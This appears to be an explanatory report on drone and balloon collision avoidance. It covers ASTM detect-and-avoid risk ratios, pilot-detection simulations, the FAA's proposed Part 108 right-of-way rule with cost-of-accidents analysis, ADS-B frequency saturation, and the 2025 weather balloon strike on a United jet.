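These figures come from earlier editions of the standard. Katz and colleagues cited the 0.18 limit in 2022, and later research gives 0.30 as the limit in the 2020 and 2023 editions. ASTM published a new edition, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, in May 2025. Its public summary mentions "specific safety performance thresholds" but gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether 0.18 and 0.30 still apply.

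Two months later, ASTM began work on the next version. The plan, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), begins with a review of the risk ratios and also calls for guidance on "new probabilistic definitions" of loss of well clear and of the stand-in for a collision. The 2025 edition may therefore no longer rely on fixed distances alone.

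According to the summary, the standard covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots, mostly below about 1,200 feet. It also assumes that a drone will encounter small crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. This assumption matters because a risk ratio measures danger per encounter. If drones meet ten times as many aircraft and the ratio stays the same, there will be ten times as many near collisions.

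### Comparing a drone with two pilots

A common argument for the limits is that a drone should endanger a crewed aircraft no more than another crewed aircraft would. This is demanding because either of two pilots can act to avoid a collision, while a drone that the pilot cannot see must avoid it just as reliably on its own.

Katz and colleagues' 2025 review cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and about 62 if both do, so equipping the second aircraft cuts the risk by roughly another factor of 8.

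Underhill and colleagues used simulations to compare ASTM's 0.30 limit with two pilots watching for each other. They started from a formula that John Andrews had fitted to flight trials:

sighting rate = β × (A ÷ r²) × e^(−2.996 r ÷ R)

Here A is the visible area of the other aircraft, r is its distance, R is the visibility and β represents how effectively the pilot searches. An aircraft is easier to see when it is larger or closer, and harder to see in haze. The simulation updated each pilot's chance of seeing the other aircraft throughout the encounter. Each aircraft began to manoeuvre ten seconds after its pilot saw the other.

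The two simulated pilots achieved risk ratios between 0.004 and 0.24, depending on visibility and how well they searched. All of these are better than the drone's limit of 0.30. The case for the limit therefore depends on drones being much smaller than crewed aircraft, which makes a near mid-air collision with a drone less likely to be an actual collision.

| Encounter | Risk ratio | Chance that a near collision is a collision | Product |
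|---|---|---|---|
| Two crewed aircraft | 0.004 to 0.24 | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.006 |
| Drone at the ASTM limit and a crewed aircraft | 0.30 | 0.0006 to 0.001 | 0.00018 to 0.0003 |

The product is the chance of a collision in an encounter that would have been a near collision if nobody had acted. By this measure, the drone is at least 20 times safer than the worst-performing pair of pilots but two to three times more dangerous than the best pair. Underhill and colleagues still conclude that drones at the limit are at least as safe as pilots, because their simulation overstated the pilots' performance. It used search effectiveness values as high as Andrews's original figure of 17,000, and a computer chose the pilots' escape maneuvers with perfect knowledge of the other aircraft's position and speed.

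The collision chances are a weaker part of the argument. The research behind them concentrated on drones with wingspans of up to 13.7 feet, but the standard allows up to 25 feet. The chances also apply to encounters in which neither aircraft tries to avoid the other. Near collisions that happen after a failed attempt to avoid them may be closer than average, or less close.

### What flight tests showed about the pilots

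Researchers at Mississippi State University then measured how well real pilots search for other aircraft. They worked for ASSURE, a group of universities that the FAA funds to study drones. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) draws on flights by 137 pilots from a university flight school. Other aircraft approached or crossed their path, and the researchers recorded whether and when the pilots saw them. The pilots did not know the purpose of the test until afterwards.

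The results gave a search effectiveness of about 2,859, one-sixth of Andrews's figure and lower than any value Underhill and colleagues had tried. The ASSURE team used this value to simulate encounters between two Cessna 172s. With a standard turn and a 12-second delay after each sighting, the risk ratio was 0.775 for one pilot alone and 0.584 for two pilots together. If the pilots' failures were independent, the second ratio would be the square of the first, 0.60, which is close to the simulated result.

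These results strengthen the case that a drone at 0.30 is safer than a second crewed aircraft. It would leave about half as many near collisions as two ordinary pilots, before allowing for its smaller size. However, the pilots were students, and the team's eye-tracking data suggested that experienced pilots scan more widely, so a broader group might do better than 0.584.

ASSURE also concludes that the simulations support a ratio of 0.30, but it relies on favourable cases. In one of its two examples, which gives a ratio of 0.297, both pilots turn at three times the standard rate only six seconds after a sighting. The other, which gives 0.309, also uses a six-second delay and assumes better eyesight than the average result. The team tried 16 combinations of turn rate and delay for two Cessnas at average search effectiveness, and only four gave 0.30 or lower. All four used a faster turn than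 standard and a delay of six seconds or less, about half the FAA's 12.5-second reaction time.

The simulations thus show that 0.30 is stricter than ordinary pilot performance, but not that it is the right limit. The ASSURE team deliberately chose demanding cases to favour safety without making the standard impossible to meet. Underhill and colleagues suggest that more realistic pilot models could justify a looser limit. However, growing drone traffic is a reason to keep the limit strict, since even a drone that is safer per encounter can add to the total number of collisions.

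### Choosing a direction with little warning

Callari and colleagues studied what a delivery drone should do when it detects an aircraft less than a kilometre away. The drone has seconds to act and cannot stray far from its route, because there may be obstacles or other drones nearby. In their main simulation, it could move up to 30 metres in any direction across its path, and it started back towards its route 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began.

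One policy is to steer the drone directly away from the point where the aircraft will probably pass. However, cameras judge distance poorly, so the drone's estimate of that point may be badly wrong. The researchers based a second policy on the pattern in these errors. They reasoned that the aircraft's possible positions lie close to a flat plane containing the directions in which the drone and the aircraft are flying. The drone therefore moves at right angles to this plane, which takes it farther from all the likely positions at once, whereas moving within the plane could take it towards the aircraft's true path. When both are flying roughly level, the plane is roughly horizontal, so the drone climbs or descends.

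The researchers tested both policies in 10,000 simulated encounters, using a model of the flight controller in Amazon's MK30 drone and the known errors of its detection system.

| Other aircraft | Collisions with no avoidance | Steering away from the predicted point | Steering away from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopters | 234 | 38 (16.2%) | 16 (6.8%) |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 22 (18.6%) | 12 (10.2%) |
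| Ultralights | 62 | 20 (32.3%) | 5 (8.1%) |
| Hot-air balloons | 566 | 1 (0.2%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| All | 980 | 81 (8.3%) | 34 (3.5%) |

The second policy did much better and also caused fewer new collisions, nine compared with the first policy's 48. But the overall percentages look better than they should, because more than half of the original collisions were with balloons, which the drone almost always avoided. Without the balloons, 19% of collisions remained under the first policy and 8% under the second.

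The best policy also depends on how much room the drone has. When the researchers halved the vertical room to 15 metres, the order reversed, with the first policy failing to prevent 8.8% of collisions and the second 12.7%. The second policy usually sends the drone up or down, so the tighter limit affects it more. A better system would account for how far the drone can move in each direction.

These percentages can't be compared with the ASTM limits. For every type except balloons, Callari and colleagues counted a collision only if the aircraft came within 7 metres (about 23 feet) horizontally and 3.5 metres (about 11 feet) vertically. A drone that passed 60 feet below a helicopter would count as a success in their study but as a near mid-air collision under the standard definition. The narrower test is reasonable because their system is a last resort for when planning and earlier changes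 of route have failed, but the results give little information about whether the drone stays well clear.

### Aircraft that do not broadcast

By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 requests to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. The agency had accepted cameras, microphones and ground radar in at least one case each, but GAO found that most approvals relied on ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. A drone with no other sensor cannot detect an aircraft that does not broadcast, and the pilot of that aircraft is unlikely to see the drone.

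The law requires ADS-B Out only in certain airspace. Gliders, balloons and other aircraft built without an electrical system may be exempt, as may crop dusters and helicopters that fly low outside that airspace. These are some of the aircraft a drone is most likely to meet. The FAA also lets some police, security and military flights switch off their broadcasts, even in controlled airspace.

The effect on overall risk is easy to estimate. Suppose a drone achieves a ratio of 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast and does nothing about the rest, for which its ratio is 1. If 15% of the aircraft in its path are silent, the overall ratio is

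0.85 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.30

Half of the remaining near collisions would then involve the silent 15%. The overall figure looks acceptable even though the pilots of silent aircraft get no protection. Separate limits for the two groups prevent this kind of averaging.

Groups representing private pilots told GAO that the safest arrangement would be ADS-B In plus a second sensor. The second sensor would also help if an aircraft's transmitter failed or someone jammed GPS. One drone company objected that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous if it hits an aircraft. The objection has some merit, but it applies less to radar, cameras and microphones on the ground, which add no weight but limit where the drone can fly.

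Supporters of relying on ADS-B In also point to experience. ASTM's *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*, proposed in June 2025, would create a separate standard for systems that detect only broadcasting aircraft. It acknowledges that the main standard also requires drones to avoid aircraft that do not broadcast, but argues that several operators have won broad FAA approval through other methods of assessing risk and have met all the FAA's safety requirements since. This evidence is useful for places where nearly every aircraft broadcasts, but weaker for rural areas with gliders and crop dusters. A few years without a collision also prove little when close encounters are rare.

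In the long term, the FAA plans for all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, with the first parts of the system operating by about 2035. The agency says this will need new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. GAO found that the FAA had not yet decided who would do what or set technical milestones. It recommended that the FAA do both, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

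## The US proposal to make some pilots give way to drones

A drone that detects other aircraft only by their ADS-B broadcasts cannot avoid an aircraft that does not send them. Regulators can respond by making drones carry other sensors or by getting more pilots to broadcast. In August 2025 the FAA proposed relying mainly on pilots to broadcast. In much of US airspace, a pilot who did not would have to give way to drones.

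### What would change

Under Part 107, the current US rules for small drones, the drone must yield to every other aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight, mostly below 400 feet. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, some of these drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load. All would need lights and Remote ID, a short-range radio signal that gives a drone's identity and position.

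Part 108 drones would have "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft, meaning priority unless an exception applies. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists four exceptions. The drone must yield when the crewed aircraft is:

- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device;
- in Class B or Class C airspace, the controlled airspace around the busiest airports and many medium-sized ones;
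- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- over a Category 5 population area, the FAA's category for the most densely populated places.

Any one of these is enough. In Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas, the drone would also need some way to detect aircraft that do not broadcast.

Most pilots in Class B and C airspace must already broadcast, so the change would matter most elsewhere. AOPA (2025), the main association of US private pilots, told the FAA that crop dusters, seaplanes, ultralights and balloons mostly fly outside those classes. AOPA also objected that pilots cannot see the borders between population categories, so a pilot could lose priority mid-flight without knowing.

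The four exceptions might not apply close to structures, in areas the proposal calls "shielded areas". AOPA reads the proposal as giving drones priority there even over aircraft that broadcast, and NAAA, the crop dusters' association, reads it the same way in a summary. The FAA assumes that few crewed aircraft fly in these areas. But *Part 108*, by the helicopter association Vertical Aviation International, reports that a small sample of the association's members flew more than 40,000 hours a year within 400 feet of structures, including over 25,000 within 50 feet.

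The proposal came from a committee that advised the FAA on drone rules. In the FAA's *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022), the committee's entry for aircraft without broadcasting equipment reads "Accept Risk, Gives way below 500 feet". AOPA and other groups representing pilots dissented.

### The cheapest way to prevent a collision

The case for the proposal amounts to an argument in three steps:

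1. The duty to prevent a collision should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply.
2. A crewed aircraft can cheaply broadcast its position, which lets the drone avoid it.
3. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast should therefore lose priority.

Wing (2022), a drone delivery company that sat on the committee, made much the same case. It wanted drones to avoid every aircraft that broadcasts, and it wanted aircraft that "choose to remain unequipped" to yield to drones.

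The principle in the first step comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to minimise a sum:

total cost = cost of accidents + cost of avoiding them

The law can move towards that minimum by making whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply pay for it. Suppose 100 drones share a valley with 20 aircraft that do not broadcast, and collisions would cost an average of $100,000 a year if nobody took precautions. Beacons for all 20 aircraft would cost $4,000 a year and prevent 80% of that loss. Cameras for all 100 drones would cost $50,000 a year and prevent 85%.

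| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining cost of collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Beacons on all the aircraft | $4,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Beacons on 40% of the aircraft | $1,600 | $68,000 | $69,600 |
| Cameras on all the drones | $50,000 | $15,000 | $65,000 |

Beacons are a much better choice than cameras if every pilot carries a beacon, but cameras are cheaper overall if fewer than about 46% do. A 1972 article by Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff allowed for this by asking who is best placed both to compare the costs and to act on the comparison. By that test, the FAA would need to know how many pilots would carry a beacon, as well as what one costs.

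### What a beacon costs and whether it works

The low price of portable beacons supports the proposal. They typically cost less than $1,000, according to *Portable Electronic Conspicuity (EC) is Drone Repellent*, a page from uAvionix, which makes them. uAvionix's *Proven, Portable, and Perfectly Positioned* cites FAA data that 20,000 to 30,000 US aircraft lack ADS-B Out. At $1,000 each, beacons for all of them would cost at most $30 million.

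The FAA expects about 1.18 million commercial drones in the United States by 2029. If a tenth of them flew under Part 108, the $30 million for beacons would come to about $250 per drone, so a camera or microphone system would have to cost less than that to be cheaper. This estimate is rough because it uses a seller's price, may leave out ultralights and paragliders, and doesn't account for ground radar that can serve many drones.

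Availability is a bigger problem. Vertical Aviation International (2026) told the FAA that the main suitable device was uAvionix's SkyEcho, which British and Australian regulators have approved. Its power is too low for it to get a US radio licence under the existing ADS-B rules. uAvionix expected to take about six months to bring a beacon to market once the FAA had accepted a standard. The FAA had earlier written a standard for a simpler beacon, but GAO found that no manufacturer produced one, partly because of the development cost.

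A beacon can also fail without the pilot noticing. US government tests in 2024 found that the beacon's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure can each weaken the signal, and that these losses multiply. The SkyEcho has lights that show it is on and transmitting, but it does not warn of other faults. Under the proposal, a pilot whose beacon failed would lose priority at the same moment the drone lost track of the aircraft. Vertical Aviation International therefore recommends an audible alarm.

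The second step of the argument also requires the drone to receive the signal. AOPA points out that the proposed beacons transmit only to other aircraft, while the proposal does not explicitly require drones to carry a receiver. An operator who gets ADS-B data from ground stations could therefore miss a working beacon.

### A pilot cannot yield to an undetected drone

The main objection is that a pilot cannot give way to a drone without detecting it. In flight trials, pilots who knew that a quadcopter might be nearby still missed it in most encounters. AOPA also cites a 2017 study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which put the chance of detecting a typical hobby drone at well under 10%.

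Electronic equipment would not help pilots much. Part 108 drones would not transmit on ADS-B, so a pilot with a receiver would still not detect them. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that pilots' groups call this a "one-way visibility gap". The FAA designed Remote ID to help police identify drones and find their operators, not to help pilots avoid them. One researcher told GAO that some Remote ID transmitters have enough range for a pilot to avoid the drone, while others that also meet the FAA's standard have only a fraction of that range.

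The economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents helps to separate what the pilot can and cannot do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes unilateral accidents, whose risk depends only on the injurer's behaviour, from bilateral ones, whose risk the victim can also reduce. Making the victim responsible for a unilateral accident achieves nothing, because the victim cannot reduce the risk, but in a bilateral accident both sides need a reason to take care.

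Once a drone and an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position are both in the air, usually only the drone can act to avoid a collision, so the encounter is close to unilateral. Before take-off it is bilateral, because the pilot can also reduce the risk by fitting a beacon. Shavell's analysis therefore supports a duty to broadcast, if a working beacon is available, but not a duty to yield to a drone the pilot cannot detect.

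Shavell also showed that the amount of an activity matters as well as the care people take. If operators are liable only when careless, a careful operator pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no reason to consider them when deciding how many flights to make. Strict liability, under which the operator pays even when careful, corrects this in unilateral accidents. The 2022 committee's safety target has a similar gap. It would limit drones to private flying's existing rate of deaths in mid-air collisions, measured, for example, per 100,000 flight hours. Like a risk ratio, such a rate does not limit total deaths as drones fly more.

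### The rule as an incentive

Supporters can reply that the rule would mainly affect a pilot's decision, before the flight, about whether to buy a beacon. On this view, it matters little that pilots cannot see drones, because a pilot with a beacon never has to yield to a drone outside a shielded area. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but did not propose this because of the cost and burden. Taking priority away from pilots without beacons is a milder way to encourage pilots to carry them.

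This reply answers part of the objection, since pilots do choose their equipment. But they already have a stronger reason to carry a beacon, because a drone may fly into them if they don't. A drone equipped to receive beacon broadcasts will avoid a pilot who sends them, whoever has priority. Taking priority away from pilots who don't broadcast would mainly weaken their legal position after a collision.

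The rule would probably affect drone operators more than pilots. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch*, an account of the public comments, that many operators backed the change because it would reduce the need for expensive detection equipment on board. So a rule meant to encourage pilots to broadcast would also discourage operators from detecting the pilots who do not. An incentive to broadcast also cannot help a pilot whose beacon has just failed, or a police crew allowed to switch off its broadcast.

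Other policies encourage broadcasting without this side effect. In *Expanding ADS-B Equipage to Enhance Aviation Safety*, Braun, a uAvionix director, describes a British rebate of up to half the price of a portable beacon and Australian grants of up to A$5,000. AOPA wants a similar subsidy in the United States. Once beacons are on sale, the FAA could also fine pilots who fly low without one, while still requiring drones to avoid those pilots.

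### Balloons

Balloons have priority over all other aircraft under the present rules because they can do little to avoid them. The Balloon Federation of America's *UAS Beyond Visual Line Of Sight Operations*, a response to an FAA consultation in 2023, explains that a balloon cannot steer sideways and is slow to start climbing. It can descend, but below 400 feet that brings it towards trees, wires and buildings. A balloonist might therefore be unable to avoid a drone even after seeing it in good time.

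A collision could also be severe. A balloonist quoted by Commercial UAV News warned the FAA that a drone could slice a balloon's fabric, letting out the hot air and forcing an immediate, uncontrolled landing.

In May 2025, an Amazon delivery drone flying at 58 knots passed about 15 feet from a balloon that was landing in Glendale, Arizona, level with its basket, according to the Balloon Federation of America's *Drone Right of WAY* (2025). The Federation says that the drone never changed course, but that Amazon told the balloon's pilot the operator had seen the balloon through the drone's camera and steered around it. If Amazon is right, the operator avoided a collision by using a sensor that did not need the balloon to broadcast its position.

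The balloonists' other complaint, that they cannot broadcast their position, would be easier to fix. AOPA counts at least 17,000 US aircraft without electrical systems, but a portable beacon has its own battery. AOPA says that balloon, glider and ultralight pilots have asked for such devices for years, though some balloon, ultralight and paraglider pilots told the FAA that carrying one is often impractical. Drones could avoid a balloon that carried a beacon, but a balloon without one would still be unable to yield.

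### Drone makers disagree about cost

Wing opposes any broad requirement for drones to detect silent aircraft. According to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*, Wing argues that the extra equipment would add weight, cost and complexity and limit flights in cities. Wing also said that the evidence does not support the requirement in Class B and C airspace and over some crowded areas. Its objection is reasonable for Class B and C, where nearly every aircraft broadcasts and a second sensor would seldom detect an aircraft that the receiver missed.

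That point conflicts with the rest of the proposal, which does not require a second sensor where silent aircraft are most common. The FAA reasons that the risk of collision is higher around large airports because more crewed aircraft fly low there. But the need for a second sensor depends on the number of silent aircraft, not on total traffic. If a drone meets 1,000 aircraft near a city and 2% are silent, it meets 20 silent aircraft. If it meets 100 in the countryside and 30% are silent, it meets 30.

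Amazon already flies drones that detect aircraft that are not broadcasting their position, and it wants the FAA to require all Part 108 drones to do the same. It argues that beacons will sometimes fail through faults or human error, and that the same sensors help drones avoid birds and kites. Amazon has a commercial reason to ask for the requirement, which would cost it less than it would cost rivals without such a system. It has also shown that a delivery drone can carry the equipment.

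AOPA argues that drone companies should pay because they are the newcomers and crewed aviation has already paid to comply with many equipment rules. This argument is about fairness, and Calabresi's test does not depend on who arrived first. Even if beacons are the cheaper precaution, the government could make drone companies pay for them.

### Why drones do not broadcast too

If drones carried ADS-B Out, pilots with receivers could detect them, and both pilots and drones could act to avoid a collision. The FAA bars most drones from transmitting it because too many signals could saturate the frequencies, congest ground receivers and make crewed aircraft harder to track.

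Saturation happens because aircraft share a frequency without agreeing when to transmit. If two messages overlap at a receiver, it may lose both. In a simple model, a message gets through only if no other message starts within one message length before or after it:

share of messages received = e^(−2 × N × r × t)

Here N is the number of transmitters in range, r is the number of messages each sends per second, and t is the length of a message in seconds. ADS-B messages on the main frequency, 1090 MHz, last 120 millionths of a second. If each transmitter sends four a second, the model gives these results:

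| Transmitters in range | Share of messages received | Total received per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 363 |
| 500 | 62% | 1,238 |
| 1,000 | 38% | 1,532 |
| 2,000 | 15% | 1,173 |
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 165 |

Beyond about 1,040 transmitters, each new one reduces the total number of messages that get through. With 5,000 in range, a receiver gets a message from any given aircraft about once every 30 seconds. In that time, two aircraft closing at 150 knots come 1.25 nautical miles nearer. The model leaves out transponder replies on the same frequency, which reduce reception further, and the ability of real receivers to recover some overlapping messages, which improves it.

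Each broadcast that makes one agent detectable therefore makes every other agent slightly harder to detect. The effect is negligible among a few aircraft but not among thousands of drones. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Conspicuity* (2024) cites a forecast of 6.5 million drones worldwide by 2030, up from 2 million in 2021. US controllers handle about 45,000 flights a day.

When a shared frequency has room for only some of the agents, it makes sense to reserve it for those that are hardest to detect by other means or least able to avoid a collision. The US rules roughly do this by having crewed aircraft transmit and drones listen, but they make the drones responsible for all collision avoidance. Drones cannot hear an aircraft that does not transmit, and giving them priority over it also removes their duty to avoid it.

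Weaker signals also save capacity. If transmitters are evenly spread, halving their range cuts the number each receiver picks up to a quarter. The proposed beacons would use low power and a less crowded frequency, 978 MHz. Wing supports that frequency partly because it would reduce clutter from distant aircraft. Pilots' attention is also limited, so they could miss a dangerous drone on a screen full of harmless ones.

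### The two-way system

For the long term, the FAA plans a two-way system in which drones and crewed aircraft would share their positions and some information about where they intend to go. A pilot could then detect a drone electronically, and the two aircraft could coordinate maneuvers to avoid a collision, as two aircraft with TCAS II do.

The Department of Transportation is studying whether mobile phone networks could carry this information. A network can schedule transmissions so they do not overlap, and send each user data only on nearby traffic. Qualcomm, which makes mobile phone chips, proposed combining a network service with direct short-range broadcasts. The direct link matters in remote areas, where a pilot flying low may have no phone coverage. MITRE, a research organisation, reported that the drone industry considers direct links between aircraft critical. However, FAA officials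 told GAO that they had no long-term plan for these links and that industry should determine its own needs.

The NBAA, which represents business aviation, argues that if every aircraft shared its position, drones could avoid them all and the right-of-way rules would not need to change. That is right as long as the equipment works, but some transmitters will always be broken or switched off. Drones would still need another sensor, or there would have to be a way to keep them apart from aircraft that aren't transmitting. ASSURE's *A54 Final Report* (2021) suggested letting pilots without ADS-B reserve airspace.

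### The comments and the final rule

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on Part 108, and more than half discussed right of way. Many commenters supported wider use of ADS-B or beacons, and some of them wanted to make these compulsory at low altitude. Others said that the new right-of-way rules would confuse pilots, or that detection equipment for drones would be too expensive and was of unproven value.

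On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation for 14 days, with seven questions. Six were about beacons, including which devices already existed, how soon others could reach the market and whether they should warn of faults. The seventh was about other ways to make crewed aircraft electronically detectable.

The dispute continued in the replies. The Small UAV Coalition, a drone trade group, wanted crewed aircraft below 500 feet to keep priority only if they broadcast their position. The Commercial Drone Alliance, another trade group, wanted to require all these aircraft to broadcast, and to have drones yield to those that do. AOPA wanted drones to detect and avoid every crewed aircraft, and crewed aircraft to have priority with rare exceptions, such as for a highly visible drone hovering at an inspection site. Ambrose expected the final rule to reaffirm that crewed aircraft have priority,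 at least in low airspace they share with drones.

The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb, an aviation news site. Until a final rule takes effect, small drones must still yield to all other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast.

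## The weather balloon that struck an airliner in 2025

On 16 October 2025 a United Airlines jet hit a weather balloon at 36,000 feet. The balloon could not detect aircraft. Balloons like it usually carry no transponder, so the jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) had nothing to detect. The remaining protections were planning, a third party who could track both, and a balloon light enough to do little damage.

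The balloon belonged to WindBorne, a US company whose balloons collect weather data for days or weeks at a time.

### The collision over Utah

United flight 1093 was flying from Denver to Los Angeles with 112 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the captain noticed an object on the horizon at about 6:43 in the morning, near Moab, Utah. Before the captain could mention it, the object hit the first officer's windshield with a loud bang. Glass showered both pilots and left shallow cuts on the captain's right arm. The cabin stayed pressurized, and the crew landed safely in Salt Lake City.

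Some people first suspected space debris. According to WindBorne's *UA1093* (2025), the company began its inquiry late on 19 October, three days after the collision, although the balloon had stopped transmitting at about the time of impact. The next morning WindBorne told the NTSB and the FAA that the object was probably its balloon.

The positions in the NTSB's report support this. The balloon last reported its position at 6:36, about 8.4 nautical miles southwest of the estimated collision point, in a 73-knot wind from the southwest. At that speed it would have reached the collision point in just under seven minutes, at 6:43. Its last reported height was 35,936 feet, and the jet was at 36,002.

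The preliminary report does not settle the cause, and the NTSB has apparently not yet published a final one.

### How the balloon steers

The balloon has no motor. It drops ballast to rise and releases gas to sink, according to WindBorne's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Winds at different heights blow in different directions, so the balloon's software steers by choosing a height where the wind blows roughly the right way.

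This works over hours but is little use for avoiding a jet. The balloon cannot move sideways through the air, and it changes height slowly. The FAA's *Part 101 Modernization Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), by an advisory committee on balloon rules, gives typical climb rates of 800 to 1,200 feet per minute. A floating balloon that drops a little ballast would probably climb more slowly. Rising 1,000 feet takes 75 seconds at 800 feet per minute and five minutes at 200.

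Every manoeuvre also uses up ballast or gas that the balloon cannot replace in flight. Frequent false alarms would therefore shorten its flight.

### Seconds to react

The jet was flying southwest at 395 knots over the ground, and the balloon was drifting almost directly towards it at about 73 knots. Their closing speed was 468 knots, or 790 feet per second.

The wind's direction doesn't affect this figure. A drifting balloon moves with the surrounding air, so an aircraft always closes on it at the aircraft's own airspeed.

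| Distance at sighting (nautical miles) | Time before impact (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 1.6 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 15.4 |

The FAA estimates that a pilot takes 12.5 seconds to react, so a pilot who saw the balloon one mile away would be too late to avoid it, and one who saw it two miles away would have about three seconds left.

The captain probably saw the object from much closer than two miles and overestimated the distance, as pilots in the drone trials did. Two miles would have left about 15 seconds before impact, plenty of time to mention it to the other pilot. A small object is also hard to identify until it is close. One ten feet across, for example, spans a fifth of a degree, the rough threshold for identifying an aircraft, only when it is about 2,900 feet away. At this closing speed, that is less than four seconds before impact.

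Even climbing at 800 feet per minute, the balloon would have risen only about 100 feet in the same 7.7 seconds. To rise 1,000 feet at that rate, it would have had to start climbing when the jet was almost 10 nautical miles away. At 200 feet per minute, it would have had to start when the jet was 39 nautical miles away.

### Notices and position reports

WindBorne had published a notice to pilots about the launch from Spokane, Washington. The notice covered the first five and a half hours of the flight and expired at 5 p.m. on 15 October, almost 14 hours before the collision. The collision happened more than 600 nautical miles from Spokane. A launch notice can warn pilots near the launch site, but it cannot protect pilots farther along the route of a balloon that flies for days.

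Position reports came closer to solving the problem. WindBorne was tracking the balloon and already offered air traffic control organisations a live dashboard, while controllers were tracking the jet. Together they had enough information to predict the conflict, since the balloon had stayed within about 200 feet of 36,000 feet for the previous hour. But the committee found that the FAA has no written procedures for controllers to handle light balloons, so a controller who saw the balloon on the dashboard would have had no standard way to respond.

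US rules ask very little of these balloons. A balloon counts as light if it stays within all of these limits:

- no single package weighs more than six pounds;
- all the packages together weigh no more than 12 pounds;
- any package over four pounds weighs no more than three ounces per square inch of its smallest face; and
- a force of 50 pounds or less is enough to break the payload free of the balloon.

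WindBorne's balloon weighed 2.4 pounds at launch. The only rule in the FAA's balloon regulations that applies to a light balloon is a general ban on hazardous operation.

The stricter rules for heavy balloons would not have helped much. *Balloon position reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator to record a heavy balloon's position at least every two hours and pass it on if controllers ask. A 73-knot wind carries a balloon 146 nautical miles in that time. *Operating limitations*, in the same code, bars heavy balloons from areas where clouds cover more than half the sky and, below 60,000 feet, from areas where visibility is under five miles. This rule makes sense only if pilots can see and avoid balloons in clear air. The weather station nearest the collision reported a clear sky and ten miles' visibility, which were within the rule's limits.

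### Designing for a collision

Neither side had any warning, so the outcome depended on the balloon's construction and the jet's windshield. WindBorne told the NTSB that it avoids using large metal or stiff parts. The balloon and its ballast container are made of thin plastic film, and the ballast is fine, fairly light silica.

The windshield has an inner and an outer pane of toughened glass, with layers of plastic between them. To be certified, it must stop a four-pound bird from coming through and hold the cabin's pressure if one pane fails. The inner pane must also be non-splintering. The windshield did hold the pressure, but glass still cut the captain. The NTSB has sent the windshield to its laboratory.

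WindBorne said after the collision that its system was "designed to be safe in the event of a midair collision". The safe landing partly supports this claim, but the captain's injuries count against it. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the collision could have been devastating in other circumstances, according to AVweb's *Possible Weather Balloon Strike on United 737 MAX*.

At first sight, a 2.4-pound balloon seems well within the limits of a windshield that can stop a four-pound bird. But the energy of an impact also depends on speed:

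energy = ½ × mass × speed²

At 468 knots, a 2.4-pound object has about 32 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 23 kilometres per hour. A four-pound bird has that much energy at about 363 knots. Jets mostly hit birds at low altitude, where the jets fly more slowly, so the balloon's lower weight is less of an advantage than it seems. The actual energy of this collision was somewhat below 32 kilojoules, because the balloon had probably dropped some ballast and part of the balloon may have missed the glass.

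WindBorne also points out that an average Canada goose weighs 8.5 pounds. This is a poor safety benchmark, because a goose weighs more than twice as much as the bird in the windshield standard.

Balloon designers cannot control a jet's speed, only the balloon's weight, shape and hardness. WindBorne's *Hardware and Software Changes* (2025) describes a long, thin ballast container nicknamed the "string bean". It hangs vertically, so a jet in level flight hits it side-on and the force spreads along its length. Doubling the contact area at the same weight would halve the average load on each square inch of glass. WindBorne's announcements include no results from impact tests, so the benefit is uncertain.

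The US rules give designers little reason to make this change. They set no density limit for payloads under four pounds, so a 3.9-pound steel bar would count as a light payload, just as a 3.9-pound bag of sand would.

### WindBorne's four changes

WindBorne's *UA1093 Update* (2025) lists the new ballast among four changes.

| Change | Type of protection |
|---|---|
| Balloons no longer float between 30,000 and 40,000 feet | Prevention |
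| Controllers receive a report every two hours, and an alert when a balloon enters or leaves their airspace | Prevention |
| Balloons steer away from aircraft using live ADS-B data | Avoidance |
| The payload is lighter and less dense | Harm limitation |

The first change is the simplest and probably did the most good right away. WindBorne says it cut the fleet's time at those heights by about half, though balloons still pass through them on the way up and down. If collision risk is proportional to time spent there, each balloon's risk would also have fallen by about half.

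The second change works only if controllers act on the emails. The alerts are more useful than the two-hourly reports, whose positions soon go out of date. Neither puts the balloon on the radar screen where controllers see aircraft.

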